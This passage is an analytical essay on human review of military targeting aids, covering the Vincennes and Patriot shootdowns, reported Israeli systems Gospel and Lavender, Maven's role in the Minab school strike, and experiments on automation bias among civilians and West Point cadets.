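The F-14 label probably began with a real signal from the wrong aircraft. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track on a separate IFF device, but the area the device monitored did not move with the track. It stayed on the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft on the ground there could have responded. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The main Aegis computer never recorded a military code for the airliner.

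The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The airliner climbed until the missiles struck, and the console of the operator who reported the descent would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously makes new information fit that belief. Fogarty also allowed that the operator may have called out the range, which was falling, and listeners may simply have mistaken it for the altitude.

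Nobody caught the error in the 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire. The large screens in front of the senior officers could not show live altitude, so the officers had to read it from a smaller text display. The captain's air-warfare adviser had one in front of him but did not check it, and later said he had no reason to doubt his colleagues. The captain, Will Rogers, had his own display set to the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots to bring the other into position had thrown books and equipment to the floor.

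The task force commander had agreed that *Vincennes* could engage, provided it warned the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he based his approval on the ship's own report that the aircraft was an F-14. A second, more senior human was in the loop, but he could not have noticed the mistake.

The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. One crew member recalled identifying it as a "Haj flight", the sailors' name for this regular service, and another described people shouting that it was a commercial aircraft. The captain judged it no threat to his ship, partly because of its course and partly because he thought F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Some people on *Sides* therefore read the data correctly, but unlike the crew of *Vincennes*, they were not in a gun battle while the aircraft headed towards them.

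Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that the investigation had blamed the operators. Fogarty's recommendations make the division between human and machine fault less clear. He called Aegis's performance excellent, but he also asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF device follow the selected track, changes that address the two readings the crew got wrong. As with the steering controls of the *John S. McCain*, equipment can work as designed and still make an error more likely.

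### Did Aegis identify a civilian airliner?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) uses the Vincennes shootdown to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. It states that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output, citing Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

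The Department of Defense investigation does not support that wording. The tapes show that Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's position, climb and IFF code, but not that it identified the aircraft as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" and that people still had to make that decision. People supplied both the "assumed enemy" and "F-14" labels.

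Even the correct data did not settle whether the aircraft was an airliner or an F-14. A steady climb along a commercial route fits an airliner much better than an attack, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed commercial routes and used the same IFF mode as airliners. Crowe thought no sensor had clearly ruled out an F-14.

The narrower claim is sound, because the system's flight data were right and the crew believed something else. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. But this does not show algorithm aversion, since there is no sign that anyone discounted the altitude because it came from a computer. The adviser said that he had "reacted to people" he considered reliable. The crew's first mistake was arguably closer to automation bias, since they accepted a code from an electronic device without confirming which aircraft had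 sent it.

### Trusting the machine, trusting each other

The Patriot crew believed a computer's wrong classification, while the *Vincennes* crew believed wrong reports from colleagues even though correct data were on their consoles. Telling operators to be more sceptical of machines might have helped the Patriot crew in Kuwait but could have made things worse on *Vincennes*. Checking a different source would have been useful in both cases, such as the battalion's air picture for the Patriot crew and the displayed altitude for the *Vincennes* crew.

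Both crews also treated the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility, but this is weak evidence because friendly and civilian aircraft can have ordinary reasons for not replying. The Tornado did not answer because its IFF was broken. *Vincennes* warned the airliner repeatedly by radio, but Fogarty thought its pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they meant.

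CSET's 2024 study compares how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis. CSET concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their choices about doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into its use. It adds that efforts to reduce the bias can succeed, but accidents remain possible.

The investigations give examples of such choices. The Army taught Patriot crews to trust the computer's classifications. On *Vincennes*, people classified the aircraft, and their classification reached the captain through several others. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer, not yet fully qualified, to coordinate the air-defence team. General George Crist, who reviewed Fogarty's report before Crowe did, thought that this had removed a double check. The trusted officer also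 had to relay reports by radio, which left him less able to assess the aircraft for himself.

These details make CSET's conclusion plausible, but the accidents cannot show how much of the difference came from doctrine. A Patriot crew believed a missile was about to hit them, while the Vincennes crew was fighting gunboats when the aircraft approached. The systems' settings can also vary. *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026) notes that Aegis, like Patriot, can engage targets under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot.

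### What the investigators could not establish

Investigators can establish a sequence of events with some confidence, especially from recordings, but memory is less reliable. Several of the *Vincennes* crew remembered the aircraft being at around 7,800 feet when the ship fired. Fogarty traced one of these memories to the altitude the system recorded 33 seconds after a missile had hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea. The tapes were also incomplete, and analysts could not recover what Rogers and his two senior officers had done at their consoles.

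The causes are more disputed, even among people who read the same record. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report had been decisive, given the other remaining uncertainties and the little time left. A 1992 thesis, reproduced in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988*, re-examined Fogarty's report and looked for organisational causes instead of stress. The reviewers were also insiders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. He later reviewed the report that contradicted him and recommended withdrawing the only reprimand, a letter Crist had issued to the air-warfare adviser.

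Accident reports cannot show how often human review works. There were two Patriot shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but the crews' failure rate depends on how often Patriot wrongly marked a friendly aircraft as a missile. If it did so twice, the crews caught none of its mistakes, but if it did so 200 times, they caught 99 per cent. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not give the number, and crews who correctly hold fire seldom prompt an inquiry. Studies that collect such cases have the same limitation. *Meaning-less Human Control*, for example, examines Flight 655, the Patriot incidents and the destruction of two other airliners, over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020.

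### From fixed rules to machine learning

The Patriot case more closely resembles that of the officer with the truck. The crew saw a label that software had assigned to an object, had little other evidence, and could approve or refuse an attack. The software was also operating in conditions its designers had not prepared it for well. Aegis supplied measurements and left the identification to people, so the *Vincennes* case is better evidence of how people read displays under pressure than of how they respond to a recommendation.

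However, a Patriot crew are also defending themselves. If they wrongly ignore a missile, they may die within the minute, so they have reason to fire at a much lower probability that the target is hostile than an officer reviewing a parked truck from a distant headquarters. That officer may also be able to wait for more footage. But an air defence crew normally face only a few threatening tracks at a time, while target-nomination software can give the officer a long list and pressure to get through it.

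Patriot also differs from a neural network in how its errors can be corrected. The RAF board could examine Patriot's classification criteria, see that they were too broad and say how to narrow them. If a neural network had mistaken the Tornado for a missile, investigators could have replayed the data and confirmed the error, but they might have found no single rule to correct. They could have retrained the network on more examples of descending Tornados, but would then have had to test whether it still recognised missiles.

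## Reports from the wars in Gaza and Iran

No government has published an inquiry into an AI targeting system comparable to those into the Patriot shootdowns and the *Vincennes*. Outsiders know about the systems used in Gaza and Iran mostly from journalists whose sources asked for anonymity, and from short official statements that dispute parts of what those sources said. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that without privileged access it is hard to identify the exact role of an AI decision-support system in a particular attack. Satellite pictures and missile fragments can show what an attack hit, but not how the staff chose it.

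### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's two best-known systems reportedly propose targets. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings and facilities that militants may be using, and Lavender marks people. The Conversation describes a third program, "Where's Daddy?", which tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families. The Conversation also cites a 2023 report that Gospel generated targets "almost automatically", which describes the system's speed but not how many of its targets were correct.

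A reviewer can usually check a building more easily than a person. An analyst can compare the building with recent pictures and consider what it is used for, though a picture won't show a command post in the basement. Nobody can see from the air whether a man belongs to Hamas's military wing, so to check Lavender's answer an analyst would have to read the intelligence about him. Even if the answer is correct, it doesn't establish who else will be in the house when he gets home.

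Most public claims about Lavender go back to *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news site, published on 3 April 2024. Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. As Fortune (2024) summarised their account, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many of certain characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people. Fortune added that it could not verify the claims.

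The dataset used to train the scoring program reportedly included some civil defence workers. If the developers had labelled them as militants, the program would have learned to classify similar people as militants, and a test using the same labels would have counted these mistakes as correct.

The officers said the military knew that Lavender was only about 90 per cent accurate. They probably meant that roughly one in ten people on the list was not a militant, which would be 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. They almost certainly did not mean that the program wrongly marked one in ten civilians, because Gaza has about two million inhabitants and the list would then have had some 200,000 names. Even if they meant the first, the error rate depends on who counts as a militant and how high a score put someone on the list, and the military has published neither.

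The claim about 20 seconds is narrower than many retellings suggest. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one source says they personally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, to make sure the person was male. According to Common Dreams, a source whom +972 calls B., and who may be the same officer, spoke of "just a few seconds". Both figures cover checking the person's identity and exclude any time that other staff spent estimating civilian harm.

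Checking a target's sex would catch an error if, say, a militant's phone now belonged to his sister, but not if the target were a male civil defence worker. +972 also reported that, early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence. This is more serious than the report of 20-second checks, because one officer's habits might be unusual, but a rule like that would have affected everyone who used the list.

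### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military acknowledges that its intelligence officers use AI. It says the output is advisory and people make the key decisions, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that criticizes the practice. Replying to the April reports, the military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Nover pointed out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military had not denied Lavender's existence.

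The two descriptions may be more similar than they sound, because a database that counts each person's suspicious characteristics and sorts people by the total produces a list much like the one +972's sources described. The factual dispute is over whether officers treated that list as a starting point for their own work or as people they could attack.

Israeli legal scholars who defend the systems point to the standard procedure of the military's intelligence directorate. A trained and authorised analyst must identify every target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and any AI tool has to fit into that procedure. These scholars also argue that the law rules out targeting without human involvement, since it measures attacks against a reasonable military commander, and a commander is a human being. (Whether the law requires a human at any particular step is, as the wording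 of Additional Protocol I shows, less clear than that.)

The procedure and the officers' testimony could both be accurate. If a rule says who must act but not what they must look at, an analyst who looks at a name for 20 seconds and an officer who then signs have followed it. The defenders have a better argument, which is that identification is only one part of a long targeting process, and an intelligence officer who worked on that part may not know what lawyers and commanders checked afterwards.

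In December 2024, the Washington Post published its own investigation of the Israeli military's use of AI. Later researchers have read its reporting as pointing to commanders' choice of what level of confidence to accept, rather than to the number of seconds an officer spent on each name.

This reading matters because whoever sets the cut-off decides about thousands of people at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people score 90 or more, and 5 per cent of them are not militants. Another 20,000 score between 80 and 89, and 20 per cent of those are not militants. With the cut-off at 90, the list contains 500 mistakes. A commander who lowers it to 80 adds 20,000 names and 4,000 mistakes in a single decision, based only on what is known about the group as a whole. If the reviewers then check only that each person is male, almost all of the 4,500 mistakes could remain on the list.

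The commander in this example may not have automation bias. Someone who knows the error rate and accepts it has not been misled by the software. The remedy is a limit on how low the cut-off can go, since a course on the dangers of trusting machines would change nothing. If the problem is hurried reviewers, the remedy is to give them more time and require them to read the intelligence. Israel quite possibly had both problems. If so, each made the other worse, because a lower cut-off sends more names to the same reviewers.

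### Maven in the Iran war

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone footage. The software company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System. It now combines over 150 data inputs, and staff use it for anything from targeting to command and control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation.

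The best-known figure for Maven's effect predates the war. CSET reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, had matched the targeting efficiency of a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison measures how much work a staff can get through and is little evidence of how many targets were right. A smaller staff also has fewer people who might notice that a target is wrong.

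The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* nevertheless states that Maven was running Anthropic's Claude during the war and helped generate and prioritise targets. No public record shows what Claude contributed to any individual target.

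Bloomberg reported that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that staff in past conflicts had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. The work included assessing how each target fitted the operation's objectives, which NATO doctrine assigns to a validation board. The board may still have discussed the targets, but the officials' account suggests that software had already done part of the assessment.

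Even members of Congress have struggled to find out how much AI was involved. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said there was "no reason to believe" it had played any part in targeting in Iran, but that she needed to know this for a fact. Mehr News Agency, a semi-official Iranian outlet, reported her remarks in *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*.

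### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces, but by early March a preliminary internal review had found the United States probably responsible. Officials have since acknowledged that outdated intelligence was a problem, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In July, Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

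Reported death tolls at the Minab school differ. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count and Bloomberg's, and *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (Press TV, 2026) gives the figure Iranian state television uses.

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |
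| Prosecutor in Minab, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Press TV, July 2026 | 168 | Not stated separately |
| Mehr News Agency | More than 170 | "Most of them schoolgirls" |

The prosecutor gave the most detailed count: 73 boys and 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. This contradicts Mehr's description of the victims, although both accounts are Iranian. Bloomberg calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children, which would be true on any of these figures.

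Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the school was on the target list because American databases still classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite pictures show that walls and new entrances separated the school from the base by 2017, and that by 2018 it had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

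The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds a New York Times finding that the targeting staff had relied on satellite imagery about seven years old in which the school did not appear. But imagery that old would date from early 2019, when the walls and the football pitch were already there. Either the imagery was older than reported, or it did show the changes and nobody recognised a school.

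The site was then entered into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and was among those recommended for the first day. On this account, people had made the mistake years earlier, and Maven carried it forward rather than finding the site itself. The officials' description does not make clear whether the software or its users made the recommendation, so there is no public proof that Maven nominated the school. A confidence output would have been little help in either case, because a program can report 99 per cent confidence that it has found the building in the file even when the file is wrong.

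The officials did criticise how people used Maven. They said some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that conducted the attack, expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why. If the officials are right, the staff showed automation bias by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong. The Patriot and *Vincennes* crews had also drawn a conclusion from a missing reply.

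Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing indicated that its software had failed, according to the Los Angeles Times. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things that the contract does not promise. Another unnamed person said that after the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it has already caught some. The function may prevent another strike like the one in Minab, but it also gives staff a better reason to assume that the software has checked the intelligence, so they would need to know how many outdated entries it misses.

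The Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm might have caught the mistake, but nobody from them reviewed the Minab site. One reason was that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Central Command's team had gone from ten members to one. Another reason was a decision to keep the units out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

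In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, which is the duty in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. A football pitch was visible in commercially available images. The mission's finding on verification does not depend on what Maven did, because the duty to check those images was the same however the target list was compiled.

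### The unpublished investigation and the September hearing

The Pentagon opened its full investigation in March, and officials say it has been nearly complete for months. In July, CNN reported that the department had delayed an intelligence review of the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources said Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still going on (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). No report had appeared by early December.

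Both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions to force the release of the investigation's final report. The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days after the investigation is complete to send the report to the Armed Services Committee. The 30 days would not start if the Pentagon never declared the investigation complete.

On 16 September, the House's human rights commission held a hearing on the humanitarian implications of military AI (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Witnesses warned that a person with an approval button may not control an AI-enabled decision, because the system can work faster than anyone can authenticate its output (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). In May, the Pentagon's inspector general had issued findings on civilian-harm staff and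 data, the two areas in which the officials Bloomberg cited also saw gaps.

The testimony describes how approval can fail in cases like the officer approving the truck after two seconds, but it less clearly describes what happened at Minab. The site went through the usual chain of reviews, so several people probably approved it, and some may have worked carefully. A lawyer who read a file describing the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and found the attack lawful would have reasoned correctly from a false premise. More time with that file would not have helped much without a recent picture of the site or the 2019 analyst's note.

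*Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials later in September. They said the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, which may have led to faulty operations. In October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote a letter raising the possibility that the military had killed the children on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot", as quoted in FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The officials Bloomberg cited described an old database entry and misplaced trust in the software that processed it, and did not mention a chatbot.

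### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the spring, during the war, and wrongly placed components of a nuclear weapons programme aboard a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An analyst at a special operations headquarters in Hawaii had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and produced a false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard report, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

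Commanders treated the report like any other. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had produced its contents, and stopped the operation. Nobody has said publicly why they took a closer look. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used.

In this case human review worked, but barely. The analyst, the first human in the loop, missed the error and then formatted it as verified intelligence, which removed a warning that later readers could have used. The officials who caught the error learned where the conclusion had come from. A rule requiring every report to mark AI-written passages would have given the commanders that information at the start, and would take little effort compared with a boarding operation.

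According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed services have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection. One source complained that there was "no real guidance" on how having a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties. This is one person's view, but it matches the gaps in the written rules.

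### When every target is lawful

The Israeli legal scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany worry about attacks on lawful targets, rather than the wrong targets discussed so far. Shereshevsky (2026) summarises their argument in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. It starts from the law of war, which forbids some attacks and permits others but never obliges anyone to attack. Armed forces have always left many lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they could not find or reach them all.

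Decision-support systems remove part of that last limit. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If each attack killed two civilians and the military advantage were large enough to make this proportionate, attacking all the targets would kill 200 civilians in the first case and 36,500 in the second. Since the proportionality rule applies to each attack separately, an officer could carefully review and correctly approve every one and still take part in destruction on a scale that no earlier staff could have organised.

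A human in the loop who checks only whether a target is lawful does not protect against this. Somebody also has to ask whether forces should attack it, as the policy adviser does in British targeting practice.

Shereshevsky describes one possible remedy, a stricter rule of proportionality for attacks that rely on decision-support systems. The law could presume an attack illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or allow civilian harm only for high-value targets. He acknowledges that states would have to agree on what "high-value" means, and that a defender who knew the number might place more fighters among civilians so that the expected harm would exceed it.

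The argument is open to doubt because target lists are only one limit on destruction. An army with 18,250 targets may have bombs for only 2,000, and it could use the longer list to choose the targets with the most military value and the fewest civilians nearby. Whether it would do so depends on its aims. Shereshevsky thinks the danger is greatest where deep hostility gives armed forces a reason to strike as much as they can, but he calls the argument theoretical. Nobody knows whether a state fighting such a war without these systems would destroy much less, or would attack as widely as its analysts could manage.

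He is equally cautious about the opposite concern, that officers will approve whatever the software proposes. He thinks legal scholars have repeated it so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence from targeting. An experiment he ran with two colleagues found no automation bias.

### What anonymous accounts can establish

There is less independent evidence than the amount of coverage suggests. Dozens of outlets have repeated the figures of 20 seconds and 37,000 names, but they all relied on the same six officers. Most of the detailed reporting on Minab comes from one Bloomberg investigation. Counting each article as separate evidence is the same mistake as an officer counting the software's 85 per cent twice because an analyst repeated it.

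The officers' testimony is strongest on what they did themselves. An officer who says "I spent about 20 seconds" is a direct witness, and the statement carries some extra weight because it admits something discreditable. The same officer is a weaker witness to how long officers in other units took, or to why a general chose a cut-off. People also have reasons for talking to reporters, which can affect what they emphasize but don't make their accounts false. Officials who opposed the cuts to civilian-harm teams might stress those cuts when they explain Minab, and Palantir has a commercial reason to stress the quality of the data.

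Some claims can be checked independently. Satellite pictures, for example, confirm that the school looked like a school. The software's role is harder to confirm because the evidence is classified. Maven's logs could presumably show when the Minab site entered the system, how high it ranked, and whether anyone opened a recent picture before approving it. In Gaza, the equivalent would be a sample of Lavender's list showing each person's score, how long the review took, and whether the person was later found to be a militant.

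Like accident inquiries, press reports seldom cover the nominations that reviewers correctly reject, so they cannot show how often review works. Researchers also cannot rerun 28 February with the same staff, deadline and faulty database but without Maven. Planners attacked the wrong buildings long before such software existed, so a wrongful strike that followed its use might have happened without it. To find out whether a recommendation changes people's decisions, researchers have to give the same case to two groups and show the recommendation to only one.

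## Experiments on whether people follow AI targeting advice

Researchers running an experiment decide who sees a recommendation and usually know whether it is right. Several teams have run experiments with students, cadets and military personnel, and their results seem to contradict one another. In two American simulations of drone warfare, people usually abandoned their own answer when a robot disagreed with it, although the robot's advice was random. In two Israeli experiments, military personnel approved fewer strikes when the target information came from AI rather than human officers.

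Researchers can't easily tell whether advice influenced someone who already agreed with it. An officer who believes a truck is a launcher, for example, might have approved the nomination without seeing the label "launcher". Some researchers therefore ask people for an answer, show them the advice and ask again. The percentage of answers that change is much higher when they count only the cases where the advice contradicted the first answer than when they count all cases.

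### Friend or enemy aircraft

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 adults to identify aircraft. One thousand came from each of Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in China and Russia, where they represented adults in cities.

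Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could tell the two apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they played ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In about one round in nine, they got no advice and their first answer stood. In the others, they received advice after answering, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

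Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, those who knew a little would overestimate their understanding (the Dunning-Kruger effect) and rely on AI too much, and those who knew a lot would recognise its limits. The results roughly matched the prediction. Participants with the least background in AI leaned slightly towards algorithm aversion, those with a little more leaned towards automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

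If the curve holds for soldiers, a one-day introduction to AI could make an officer more likely to accept a wrong label than no introduction would. The evidence for this is indirect because the researchers did not teach anyone about AI, and participants with more background in it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The background score is also a weak measure of understanding. Familiarity with AI and experience of it made up four-fifths of the score, and two factual questions made up the rest. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions correctly.

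Horowitz and Kahn defended studying members of the general public by arguing that soldiers had no obvious reason to perform differently on this task. A later experiment tested that assumption.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They had invited 529 students on a compulsory course and offered a tiny amount of course credit for finishing. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, barely more than they would have by guessing.

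The cadets also followed wrong AI advice less often. The paper reports this in two ways, both covering only the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in the count | 1,592 | 516 |
| Rounds in which the participant switched to a wrong answer that the AI had suggested | 143 | 20 |
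| As a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The AI was right in about half the rounds, so participants could follow wrong advice only in the rest. Counting only those rounds roughly doubles both rates. The model estimates also adjust for age, sex, practice results, and background and trust in AI.

Neither pair of figures shows how often wrong advice misled someone who had started with the right answer, because both include participants who had already chosen the wrong answer the AI then suggested and so could not switch to it. If people's first answers were as accurate in these rounds as in the practice rounds, about 414 of the civilians' wrong-advice rounds and 199 of the cadets' began with a correct identification. On that assumption, civilians switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 35 per cent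 of those rounds and cadets in 10 per cent. These estimates may be some way off, because the real rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds did not, but the true rates are probably higher than the published ones for both groups.

The paper's figures for algorithm aversion have a bigger problem. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 45.1 per cent of rounds for civilians and 44.4 per cent for cadets, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But they counted participants as following advice only if they switched to it, and the rounds in the table appear to include those in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. The 702 civilians played five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four out of nine, which would produce 1,560 rounds, close to the 1,592 in the paper.

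About 796 of those rounds would have contained correct advice, and the paper classes 718 civilian rounds as aversion. That would mean civilians rejected 90 per cent of the correct advice they got, and cadets 89 per cent, even though the cadets were good at the task. It is much more likely that most of the cadets counted as averse had identified the aircraft correctly, seen that the AI's answer matched and kept their own. By the same measure, an officer who recognised the launcher unaided and then saw the matching label would count as averse to algorithms.

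Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. That caveat is too mild, because their comparison of aversion with automation bias depends on counting kept answers as aversion, as does their finding that cadets were no less averse than civilians. To test either claim, they would need to count only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant.

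### "High confidence" without a figure

The researchers also varied how they described the adviser. In "high confidence" rounds, the human or AI had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions". In "low confidence" rounds, testing and training were still going on. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of high-confidence rounds and 4.6 per cent of low-confidence ones. For civilians the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to either group.

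This kind of confidence is very different from the 0.85 beside the truck. It is like telling the officer that the detection software has passed its trials, which gives no information about this truck. The experiment therefore can't show whether cadets would treat a label marked 0.85 differently from one marked 0.60.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it did not help the cadets here, because chance determined whether the advice was right and the well-tested adviser made as many mistakes as the other. The result does show that a claim about testing influenced cadets more than civilians. If a supplier exaggerated how thoroughly it had tested its software, people who give weight to testing, as the cadets did, might be easier to mislead.

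The switching rates are uncertain. The paper's summary tables show that civilians changed their answer in 23 per cent of rounds with advice and cadets in 14 per cent, but its text gives 11.6 and 6.5 per cent. The paper does not explain the difference. The figures in the text are about half as large, so they may count changes in only one direction, such as from right to wrong, but that is a guess. Cadets switched less often than civilians in both sets of figures.

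It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and ChatGPT came out in between. The researchers reply that the task of identifying aircraft had not changed. But people's willingness to believe an algorithm may well have changed after they had spent two years catching chatbots' mistakes. The civilians also came from nine countries, and the model does not adjust for country or year. Within the two samples, people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which makes it harder to credit the cadets' knowledge of AI. (A curve like the one in the larger survey could have escaped this test, which looked for a steady rise or fall.)

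### A robot that guessed

In the drone simulations, people deferred to AI much more. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 135 university students in a laboratory and 423 Americans online. Each participant flew 12 simulated missions. In each mission, eight aerial pictures of buildings appeared for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

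Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and had told them that the decisions were theirs. It did not analyse the pictures, and it contradicted people in half the missions whether or not they were right. Participants did not learn during the simulation which answers had been correct.

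| | Students in the laboratory | Americans online |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

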